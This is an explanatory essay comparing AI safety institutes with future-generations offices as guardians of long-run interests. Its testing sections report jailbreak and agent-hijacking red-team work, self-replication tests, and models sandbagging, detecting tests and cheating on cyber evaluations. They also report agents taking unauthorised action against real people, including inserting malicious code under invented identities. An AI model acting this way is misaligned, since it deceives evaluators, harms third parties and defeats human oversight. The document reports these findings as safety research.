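# AI safety institutes and future-generations bodies as guardians of the long term

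## What the two kinds of institution are

AI safety institutes and future-generations bodies are public institutions that governments have created since the early 1990s. An AI safety institute employs specialists who test advanced AI models and research the harm those models could do. A future-generations body is a public office or parliamentary committee with a general duty to consider or represent people not yet born. Either might serve as a guardian, meaning an institution that protects long-run interests against short-term decisions. The question is which kind a government should rely on to guard the long-run future against badly handled AI.

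Guardians are needed because of presentism, the tendency of political systems to favour people alive now over those who will live later. People who will be born in 2090 cannot yet vote, lobby or sue, so a minister who spends money for their benefit wins no votes from them at the next election. AI adds a technical difficulty, because even an official who cares about those people may not know whether a particular model is dangerous.

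AI safety institutes grew out of a worry that governments did not understand a new technology, and future-generations bodies grew mostly out of environmental politics. Neither kind of institution was designed precisely to guard the long term.

### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at a summit in Britain in 2023, described the frontier as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition is relative, so a model drops out of the category as better ones appear.

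An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, such as helping someone break into a computer network, and of how well its safeguards hold up against a determined user. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the developer releases the model. Most institutes rely on voluntary access for these evaluations, which means the developer lets them test the model but has no legal obligation to do so.

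An ombudsman is an official, usually elected by a parliament, who investigates complaints against public bodies and recommends remedies. Ombudsmen can rarely issue binding orders. The meaning of "commissioner" varies more. In Wales it means the holder of an independent office with a defined remit, while a European commissioner is a member of the EU's executive, closer to a minister than to a watchdog.

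### The technical institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute began as a taskforce. In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the government announced £100 million for a team to build up the state's own knowledge of large AI models. The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. That November, the government hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into a standing AI Safety Institute. The United States launched its own institute the same month.

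At a Stanford symposium in 2024, Oliver Ilott, then director of the British institute, said the "core problem for governments is one of ignorance", according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*. He argued against giving one body charge of every AI risk, because creating it "would be like duplicating government itself". The institute would study the most advanced models, and ordinary departments would deal with AI in schools, hospitals or policing. Critics thought this too narrow because it left out harms that existing systems already do. The gravest lasting risks probably lie with the most advanced models, but an institute set up to test those models has no general brief for the future.

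The UK institute took its present name, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in February 2025. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the prime minister broke up that department in July 2026. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government that supports the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the civil service's own use of AI. The institute's website still named the old department into the autumn, but by September the Cabinet Office was announcing the institute's senior appointments, as in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The move brings the testers closer to the prime minister and puts them in the same department as the people whose job is to get growth out of AI.

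No statute gives the UK institute power over companies. It cannot compel a developer to share a model, and only legislation could change that (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

The American institute has had three names in three years. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, with a budget of $10 million, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called CAISI "pro-innovation, pro-science". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Trump administration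 uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, whatever the models' capability. The opening sentence of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the wording of a NIST (2025) briefing on CAISI, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISI remains the more familiar abbreviation, and NIST still uses it for assessments from before the change.

NIST is still formally the parent body, but in practice it is becoming less clear who directs the centre. Reuters (2026), in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed a report of plans to transfer three of the centre's senior officials. The following month PBS News (2026), in *AP sources*, carried an Associated Press story that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

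Other governments quickly followed, though not all in the same way. Singapore gave the role to an existing body, its Digital Trust Centre. Canada opened an institute (also abbreviated CAISI) in November 2024 under its federal industry department, with C$50 million. The European Commission established its AI Office in January 2024. A safety unit there does the work of an institute, but the office also enforces the EU's AI Act. According to Digital Watch, none of the other early institutes had regulatory authority.

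Germany is the latest country to set up an AI safety institute. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the country's National Security Council decided to create it on 8 June 2026, and it was formally announced on 31 August. For now it is a "virtual" institute, with a small core that draws on staff at two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency. The government has yet to settle its permanent legal form. The institute will not regulate, and its scope is still rather open. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, while researchers and interest groups have pressed for a remit that includes chemical, biological and nuclear risks and the loss of human control over AI.

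### The international network

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. Official British accounts give November as the founding date because members first met that month, in San Francisco. In the founding statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), members committed to "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance".

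At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members dropped "safety institutes" from its name. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, as the government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten similar organisations besides the British one, but the official list has nine. Germany intends to join as the eleventh member. China and India are not members.

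The network mostly produces evaluation methods. It had just completed its first joint guidance when it met in Seoul in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities in a test, and make results comparable between evaluators. This is useful if governments are to agree on what a dangerous result looks like, but it gives nobody authority to act on one.

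### The future-generations bodies

Future-generations bodies, the second kind, are older and much more varied. Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a deep recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Seventeen members of parliament sit on it. Once in each electoral term the government submits a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. The committee is a forum for politicians to think ahead, and it does not handle complaints or prosecute anyone.

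Israel set up a stronger body in 2001, when an amendment to the Knesset Law created a Commissioner for Future Generations inside the parliament to examine bills for their long-term effects. Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, served a single term and left in 2006. No one succeeded him, and the Knesset repealed the provision in 2010.

Hungary chose an ombudsman. Environmental campaigners had lobbied for a guardian since about 2000, and in 2007 parliament amended the ombudsman law to create a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations. Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, took office the next year. He handled complaints from the public and commented on legislation. Since 2012, under a new constitution and a new ombudsman act, the role has continued at a lower rank, as a deputy to the general Commissioner for Fundamental Rights.

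Campaigners elsewhere now usually cite the Welsh model. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to pursue long-term well-being goals and creates a commissioner to advise them and monitor their progress. This gives the commissioner a general law to point to, which the Israeli office never really had. Sophie Howe became the first commissioner in 2016, and Derek Walker took over in 2023.

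Malta argued for a guardian of future generations at the United Nations before the 1992 Rio Earth Summit. In 2012, its parliament provided for a Guardian of Future Generations in the Sustainable Development Act.

Finland's approach has also spread. Chile's senate and Lithuania's parliament both have committees on the future, the Lithuanian one dating from 2020.

Two recent additions are above the national level, and both are weaker than their titles might suggest. Since December 2024 the European Commission has had a member for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, whose portfolio also covers youth, culture and sport. He belongs to the executive, so he cannot be an outside check on it. At the United Nations, member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. They took note of the secretary-general's proposal for a special envoy but did not create the post.

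### Eight institutions side by side

| Institution | Founded | Legal basis | Parent body | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Government decision; no statute | Cabinet Office | Test frontier models, research risks, advise government |
| US CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | 2023 | Executive decision | NIST, Commerce Department | Voluntary testing agreements, national-security evaluations, standards |
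| EU AI Office | 2024 | Commission decision; powers under the AI Act | European Commission | Enforce rules on general-purpose models; evaluate them |
| German AI Safety and Security Institute | 2026 | National Security Council decision | Nucleus at two federal agencies | Assess frontier AI for government |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | 1993 | Parliamentary committee, permanent since 2000 | Parliament | Reply to the government's report on the future |
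| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations | 2001 (repealed 2010) | Amendment to the Knesset Law | Knesset | Examine bills for long-term effects |
| Hungary's commissioner, now deputy commissioner | 2008 | Ombudsman legislation | Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights | Investigate and comment on harm to future people |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | 2016 | Act of 2015 | Independent office with Welsh Government funding | Advise and monitor public bodies |

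The two families differ most in their legal basis. Legislatures created nearly all the future-generations bodies, while ministers and officials created nearly all the institutes and can rename, move or merge them without asking a legislature. The EU AI Office is the main exception. But a statutory basis doesn't guarantee that a body will last, since Israel's parliament created its future-generations body by statute and later abolished it the same way.

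### Five standards of comparison

Expertise means the ability to judge a technical claim about AI without taking the developer's word for it. Staff numbers are a rough guide to this. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and no future-generations body has anything comparable. Still, a guardian might not need to run the tests itself if it can tell a good test from a bad one, though how much knowledge that takes is disputed.

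A body's formal independence is what the law guarantees about its appointments, budget and right to publish, while its actual independence is how freely it behaves. A body can have one without the other. A commissioner with a protected term may avoid quarrels with the ministers who set the budget. A unit with no legal protection may speak bluntly because the prime minister listens to its director, though that freedom tends to end when the prime minister leaves office.

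A public body is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees or answers to, whether companies or governments, over the public interest. It is exposed to capture when it has reasons to favor those interests or is under pressure to do so, and it can be heavily exposed without having given way. For example, an institute that needs a company's permission to see a model has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. Hiring experts also increases exposure, because the people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the firms that build them and may want to work there again.

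Durability is how well an institution's function survives a change of government, a budget cut or a loss of political interest. A guardian's function has to last a long time because the interests at stake run for decades or more. Whether the institution keeps its name is a poor measure of durability. Hungary's office survived its reorganisation, but at a lower rank, while the American institute has stayed within NIST through two changes of name.

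A body's ability to speak for long-run interests depends partly on its mandate, which determines whether it has been asked to consider people beyond the next few years and whether it may say publicly that a policy harms them. It also depends on whether the body is willing to speak and whether anyone in power listens. AISI defines its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". An institute can do that well without ever taking a position on what people today owe to those who will live in the next century.

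## The case for technical AI institutes as guardians

Supporters of technical institutes think the gravest threat to future people is a catastrophe that AI causes fairly soon. They argue that specialists who can find out what a model can do, ideally before its public release, have the best chance of preventing one, and that a guardian doesn't need a theory of duties to future people to do this.

### The information gap

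A company that trains a frontier model knows how the model did in internal tests, what safeguards it will have and where early versions of those safeguards failed, while a minister knows little beyond what the company has chosen to publish. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from DSIT, the science department that first housed the UK institute, described "large insight gaps between industry, governments, academia, and the public". The department attributed these gaps to commercial pressure, legal obstacles and the complexity of the technology. Even if a law forced companies to publish everything, a department without specialists could not interpret the results.

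In 2023 only a few private organisations were testing the most advanced models, and the companies that built the models did most of the testing. They followed no common standard, and nobody outside could verify what they reported. A government that wanted to know whether a new model could help someone make a chemical weapon had to ask the company that was about to sell it. The main argument for technical institutes is that a guardian in that position, however long its horizon, can repeat the company's assurances or its critics' fears but can't tell which are right.

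The case for having the specialists work for the state rather than a university is less obvious. DSIT argued that some tests require very sensitive national-security knowledge that only governments have. Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest gave another reason in their study of the first institutes, which Iyer (2024) summarises in *From Safety to Innovation*. They argued that a place in government gives an institute authority, legitimacy and resources, and so more leverage over companies reluctant to open up their models. Iyer adds that the institutes have been fairly free of ordinary bureaucracy, perhaps because they have so little power to regulate.

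### Why the long term comes into it

According to DSIT, some experts fear that humanity could lose control of advanced systems "with potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". Two years later, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described the worst case as "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control", an outcome that is uncertain but severe enough to deserve close attention.

The argument depends on the risk of permanent, irreversible disaster. Societies recover from most disasters, so most of the harm falls on people alive at the time, but an irreversible disaster also harms everyone born afterwards. A team that finds a dangerous ability in an AI model in 2026, and persuades the developer to deal with it, may protect people in 2126 without knowing what they will want. The team also doesn't have to ask voters to care about those people, because voters want to avoid the catastrophe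 for their own sake.

The founding paper leaves most of this reasoning implicit. Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, mentioned future generations in her foreword, but as people who would enjoy AI's benefits. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote as the institute's director about staff who had come to help navigate AI's challenges "safely and securely for decades to come". These remarks are a thin basis for calling AISI a guardian of future generations. Supporters can reply that motive matters little, since a flood barrier protects later residents whatever its builders intended.

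The reply covers only harm that begins with something a test can detect. Donelan also warned that AI could concentrate "unaccountable power into the hands of a few", and no test of a single model would show that happening. Supporters would probably answer that slow harm leaves time for correction. It often does, but a small group with enough power might be able to block the correction.

### From access to publication

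AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes how the UK institute tests a model. The process starts with an access agreement, and AISI asks for much more than an ordinary customer gets. Alongside the version meant for the public, it wants a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, the testers can't learn how much it knows, and somebody else may later find a way round the refusal. AISI also wants to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, and talk regularly with the engineers who know it best. In return, it restricts what it learns to the staff who need it and gives each company and each test a code name.

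AISI can't test everything, so it has concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. It admits that this approach could miss other dangerous systems. It chooses risks by how much harm they could do, whether government expertise would help, and whether anyone else is already doing the work. In 2024 its list covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards.

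For each risk, staff try to write down a pathway to harm. They ask who the attacker would be, what that person can't do now, and which of the model's abilities would let them do it. They base the tests on the answers. If the worry is novices, for instance, the testers should question the model as a novice would.

Before the model arrives, staff also write up the methods and scoring and draft the report, including the kinds of headline claims they expect to make. They do this mainly to save time, because the release may be close. It probably also makes it harder to fit the conclusions to the results afterwards.

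Testing then proceeds in tiers:

- The first tier is automated and takes a few days. The model answers sets of questions and attempts practical tasks, and a second model marks many of the answers using a guide written by experts.
- If the results show a worrying advance on earlier models, staff spend one or two weeks refining their prompts by hand and bringing in some experts.
- A large jump leads to several weeks of intensive work. This can include trials that compare people who have the AI with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

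AISI presented the tiers as an ideal it was working towards, and it did not know how reliably the cheap tests would show when the expensive ones were necessary. This is a weakness, because if the first tier misses a danger, AISI may never run the later ones.

AISI staff test a model's safeguards by attacking them. They look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests its developer wants it to refuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one such exercise. Starting in May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in two forthcoming products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes and internal policies, and let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. The teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities,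 OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked them again.

CAISI, the American institute, found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent that summer. Its staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, then worked out how to combine them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have given an intruder control of the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

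Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one attack by the institutes' testers exposed such a basic weakness that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching the flaw.

Both accounts come from companies with an interest in showing the partnership at its best. OpenAI also pointed out that the testers had tools and information that real attackers would lack, so criminals might never have found some of the flaws. Still, NIST credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements at both companies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. A guardian without technical staff could hardly have brought about these repairs.

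The developer receives the findings privately, ideally before release, and decides what to do about them. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes the institute as a "secondary check" that is not responsible for release decisions. Much therefore depends on the companies' goodwill.

AISI publishes its findings last, and only in part. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test, and it withholds commercial and security-sensitive results. For its first two years, AISI shared findings mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has since become more willing to publish unfavourable findings about named developers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new model carried out unauthorised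 attacks more often than two of its predecessors. AISI ran this test before the model's public release.

### What the tests have found

In December 2025, AISI published the combined results of two years of testing on more than 30 models. It sorted cyber tasks by the experience a human would need and usually gave each model ten attempts at each task. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of the tasks suited to someone early in a security career. Two years later, the best models completed half. During 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one task normally requiring more than ten years' experience.

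AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. At that pace, task length would double about ten times in a four-year parliamentary term. Nobody knows whether the pace will last, but a guardian that reviewed AI only once in each parliament would be relying on badly outdated information.

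AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates scored about 40%. Models overtook them in 2024 and by 2025 were scoring up to 60% higher. In a separate study, non-experts wrote plans for a virology experiment. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). A feasible plan doesn't guarantee a successful experiment, but AISI also reported that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

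AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one system, but more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Robustness depended mainly on how much work the developer had put into defence. Governments can act on this finding, because it means that safeguards won't automatically improve as models become more capable.

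The tests most relevant to permanent catastrophe measure self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. On 11 simplified tasks, the success rate rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models in summer 2025. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed at self-replication in the real world.

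A narrower evaluation from July 2026 shows how testing can help a government estimate how long it has to prepare for new AI abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, nobody can recall it or reliably keep its safeguards in place. The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is therefore roughly how long defenders have before a new ability becomes available without reliable safeguards.

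AISI gave the models 70 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. The strongest open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI then ran each model ten times through a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The open model was cheaper, at an estimated $46 for a full run compared with about $85 for a closed model.

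The seven-month figure rests on weaker evidence, because AISI had far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The comparison also does not show whether open models will match the leap that closed ones made in April 2026. AISI and CAISI soon followed up by jointly testing Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

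AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests of both models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI staff built the network with no deliberate way in and had its design reviewed for security. Both models broke through with their cyber safeguards off. A year earlier, models had mostly failed the second and third of nine stages on one of AISI's older networks, where the designers had planned the attack route.

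### Inspect

AISI runs its tests on Inspect, a software framework it wrote and then released for free in April 2024. A tester supplies the tasks and a scoring method. Inspect gives the tasks to a model, lets the model use tools or work through many steps, and grades the result. Testers can run the same task on different models and compare the scores.

AISI has kept adding to it, according to the institute's list of releases. Inspect Evals, released in November 2024, is a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. A later toolkit helps testers isolate AI agents from other systems, and Inspect Scout helps them analyse the long transcripts that agents produce. In June 2026 AISI released more of its research software with an engineering playbook.

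Several other national institutes use Inspect, as do independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, and AI safety non-profits. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard. Inspect supports the case for institutes as guardians because it lets a small country set up an institute without writing its own software, and lets outsiders repeat at least some of the British tests. It can't provide access to an unreleased model, or the confidential tests that AISI considers too dangerous to share.

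### What a passed test can't show

A model might pass all these tests and still be dangerous, and the institutes have always been open about this. DSIT wrote at the outset that the goal was not to designate any system as "safe", and in 2024 AISI said the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certificates.

Testers may not find everything a model can do. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model and, without changing the model itself, raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. AISI often lacks the access to train a model further, and it doesn't always give models as much computing power as they could use. Outsiders will have far longer to experiment after a release than AISI had before it.

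Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, could hide a dangerous ability until after release. AISI confirmed that models can sandbag when a tester tells them to. It then searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging and found none, although in a few cases a model detected the test and acted differently. The search relied on an automated monitor that looked for explicit reasoning about underperforming, and AISI conceded that the monitor might miss subtler cases.

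Tests can also overstate a model's capabilities if it succeeds by cheating. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in one analysis had sometimes tried to get round the rules of a cyber test, for example by searching the internet for the answer. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards is not a reliable check, because they called their own conduct wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff therefore review transcripts by hand before publishing. To the best of their knowledge, no cheating has distorted the published results, but the review is slow and may get harder as models improve.

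A week after that report, one of AISI's own tests went wrong. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber exercise took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to see their full abilities. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Supporters can fairly say that the exercise exposed dangerous behaviour before more capable models came into wide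 use, but it is awkward for them that AISI came close to causing the kind of accident it exists to prevent.

The institutes' general reply is that they offer an early warning, which can be valuable even if a test that finds no problems proves nothing. When testers break a safeguard, they show that it is weak, whatever else they may have missed, and the developer can repair it. This limited claim seems right, and it is a good answer to anyone who would rather not test at all.

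A clean test result is less reassuring when the aim is to protect the long term. Missing a danger is the most serious error in that case, because an irreversible catastrophe leaves no second chance, and tests are worst at ruling out missed dangers. A minister under pressure to approve a popular product may also take "we found nothing" to mean "it is safe", however carefully the testers word their report. AISI researchers have argued that people's ability to oversee AI systems may decline over time. If it does, a clean result would become weaker evidence of safety as the models became more dangerous.

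## The case for bodies that represent future generations

Supporters of future-generations bodies think democratic governments routinely accept too much danger to people who haven't been born yet, for reasons that better testing would not remove. A laboratory can measure how much a model helps a novice plan a virology experiment, but it can't settle how much danger people alive today should be allowed to impose on later generations. Supporters want someone in public office whose job is to speak for those generations.

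### Why governments neglect the future

Under democratic principles, the people bound by a law should have a say in making it, and many of today's laws will bind people who are not yet born. The Brundtland Report, the 1987 United Nations study that popularised the idea of sustainable development, noted that "future generations do not vote; they have no political or financial power" (quoted in Zwarthoed (2018), *Political Representation of Future Generations*, a survey of the philosophical debate). If these people are to have any voice now, someone else has to hold office on their behalf.

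In *Representing future generations*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) traced presentism to four sources. People prefer benefits that come soon, and a responsive government turns that preference into law. Democratic theory also gives special weight to those who feel a law's effects, since they are supposed to judge it best, and nobody can yet feel effects a century away. Politicians hold office for a few years, so even a conscientious minister wants results before leaving. Older voters are numerous, which tilts policy towards them. Thompson's example is American Social Security, which taxes younger workers for pensions they can't expect to receive on the same terms.

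Thompson saw some merit in presentism, because a government that answers to living people is less likely to sacrifice them for a utopia. Democracies also seem to treat later generations better than autocracies do. In *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy points to their better records on forests, public finances and early childhood education. So the case is for repairing democracy, and a guardian that overrode it could easily do more harm than the presentism it was meant to correct.

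The case for these bodies also depends on the kind of harm involved. Caney, in *Political Institutions for the Future*, separates policies that waste living people's own future from policies that break obligations to later generations. He cites research on Hurricane Katrina, which found that Americans paid 15 times more for work after the disaster than preparation would have cost. Most of the people who lost out were already alive and could vote, so the example supports better planning more than it supports a body that represents future generations. Climate change is a better example for supporters, because many of the people it will hurt most have not been born.

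Better information is not enough to overcome short-termism. *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, by John and MacAskill, sorts the causes of short-termism into what officials know, what they want and what their institutions let them do. A technical institute mainly improves what officials know, but a minister who fully understands a risk still faces an election, hostile news coverage and donors with short horizons.

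Zwarthoed distinguishes two ways to argue from this diagnosis to representation. In the argument from justice, the office is a tool for sharing benefits and burdens fairly between generations, and a government should scrap it if it doesn't work or costs more than it achieves. In the argument from democracy, everyone whose interests a decision will probably affect has a right to take part in it, through a representative if necessary.

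The democratic argument supports too strong a conclusion. John and MacAskill expect future people to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one, so if everyone had an equal vote, the living would have almost no say. Its defenders have to explain why future people should get a voice, or perhaps a limited veto, but not a majority. The argument from justice avoids this problem and also provides a standard for checking an office's results.

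### Trustees of the democratic process

Thompson proposed trustees who would protect future citizens' ability to govern themselves and let those citizens decide most other questions about their own welfare. This role is narrower than the phrase "representing future generations" suggests.

Thompson came to this through problems in the theory of justice. John Rawls had asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society or their generation. Thompson pointed out that self-interested people in that position have little reason to save for remote descendants, because they can't change what earlier generations did and their concern for their own descendants fades after a few generations. Rawls later required them to choose a savings rule they would want all previous generations to have followed. Thompson thought this a good starting point, but it brings in a moral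 commitment that the original set-up was meant to do without.

A harder difficulty is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Suppose a government adopts an energy policy that uses up resources. The policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. The people alive a century or so later would never have existed under a different policy, so it is hard to say that the policy made any of them worse off. González-Ricoy thinks most philosophers believe the problem can be overcome, for instance by assigning rights to whoever comes to exist rather than to particular individuals. Thompson avoided it by having his trustees protect a process, so they need no identifiable clients.

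The rule Thompson proposed has a modest and an ambitious version. Under the modest version, citizens should leave their successors at least as much capacity for collective decision-making as they have. Thompson borrowed this idea from John Locke, who held that a person may take land if "enough, and as good" is left for others. Under the ambitious version, each generation should increase its successors' control as far as it can without reducing its own. Thompson recognized that this might be too demanding, and did not think he had to choose between the two versions.

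He wrote about constitutions and electoral systems, not frontier models, but his rule also applies to a danger that model testing misses. Michelle Donelan warned that AI could put unaccountable power into the hands of a few, which would take control of government away from future citizens. A trustee could object to that even if every model involved had passed its safety tests.

Thompson based his design on the tribunes of the Roman Republic, who stood outside ordinary politics and could veto laws to protect the plebeians. He rejected reserved seats in parliament because members for the future would need an electorate, and the schemes for creating one either give some citizens an extra vote or have the state decide which groups may stand. He preferred an independent commission or a citizens' assembly. Either body might suspend a measure until a court reviewed it, or make the government publish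 a "posterity impact statement" justifying any damage to future citizens' democratic capacities. He called such powers speculative gestures, and no country has adopted the whole scheme.

### Why supporters want a broad mandate

*Institutions for Future Generations*, a collection of essays edited by González-Ricoy and Gosseries (2016), describes many other designs. Eight of its chapters propose bodies whose main purpose is to make policy more future-oriented, including an ombudsman, a world climate bank and Thompson's trustees. Ten more look at ordinary institutions, such as pension funds and universities, that could take a longer view, so a government doesn't need a special office to take the future into account. People who do favour a special office usually want it to have a wide remit.

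The case for these bodies is partly practical, because long-run harm rarely stays within one ministry. A decision about data centres, for example, affects energy, land, water and tax revenue, and each department can treat most of the consequences as another department's responsibility. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, in the prime minister's office, tries to address this by training officials across the civil service. In *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*, Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) give it credit for this but doubt that the model would transfer easily to Britain, because one party has governed Singapore for more than half a century.

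Another reason is that AI may not be the next great danger. Jones and colleagues list synthetic biology, geoengineering and distributed manufacturing alongside AI, and an institute staffed by machine-learning engineers has no particular reason to notice problems in those fields. John and MacAskill would give research bodies inside government a mandate to report on everything of long-term importance, so that they could adapt as circumstances changed over decades.

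The most fundamental reason for future-generations bodies is that they can ask what a society should want from a technology. AISI can find out whether a safeguard resists attack, but it is seldom asked whether a country should want an economy that depends on a few firms' models, or how much work and judgement people should hand over to machines. Smith (2019), in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations*, argues that expert knowledge is of limited use in long-term policy because value judgements are usually central to it. On this view, a body that knows only how to make a technology safer starts too late, after others have decided what the technology is for.

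A broad mandate doesn't automatically fill this gap in the case for technical institutes. An office that may examine everything has to choose what to focus on, and most have chosen the environment. Jones and colleagues found that only Israel's mandate was clearly written with danger from new technology in mind, as the notes to its law mentioned genetic engineering. That seems slightly harsh, since by their own account Finland's committee must cover the social effects of technological development. But they sensibly concluded that any new British body should have an explicit duty to consider existential risks from technology, meaning risks of human extinction or the end of civilisation.

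### What these bodies can do

Finland's Committee for the Future has the weakest powers. It replies to the government's report on the future, gives opinions to other committees that ask for them, and investigates topics of its own choice. It does not routinely scrutinise bills. In *Protecting the Interests of Future Generations*, Anderson cites a former vice-chair, Oras Tynkkynen, who described a staff of three, a very small budget and ambitious colleagues who preferred to spend their time elsewhere. Yet Jones and colleagues report that the government has tended to adopt the committee's responses. Advice from fellow politicians can carry more weight than the same advice from outsiders.

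Wales goes further by pairing its commissioner with legal duties on public bodies. The 2015 Act originally covered the Welsh Government and 43 other public bodies. They must set well-being objectives and follow certain ways of working, including thinking long-term. The commissioner can advise them, do research, carry out formal reviews and make recommendations. A year before each Welsh election, the commissioner also publishes a report on what the bodies should improve.

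Under the Act, a Welsh public body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation from the commissioner's formal review, unless it has good reason not to or chooses another course. It must publish its response and explain any refusal. Jones and colleagues therefore overstate the commissioner's power when they describe the recommendations as binding. The commissioner also has no special right to delay bills in the Welsh parliament.

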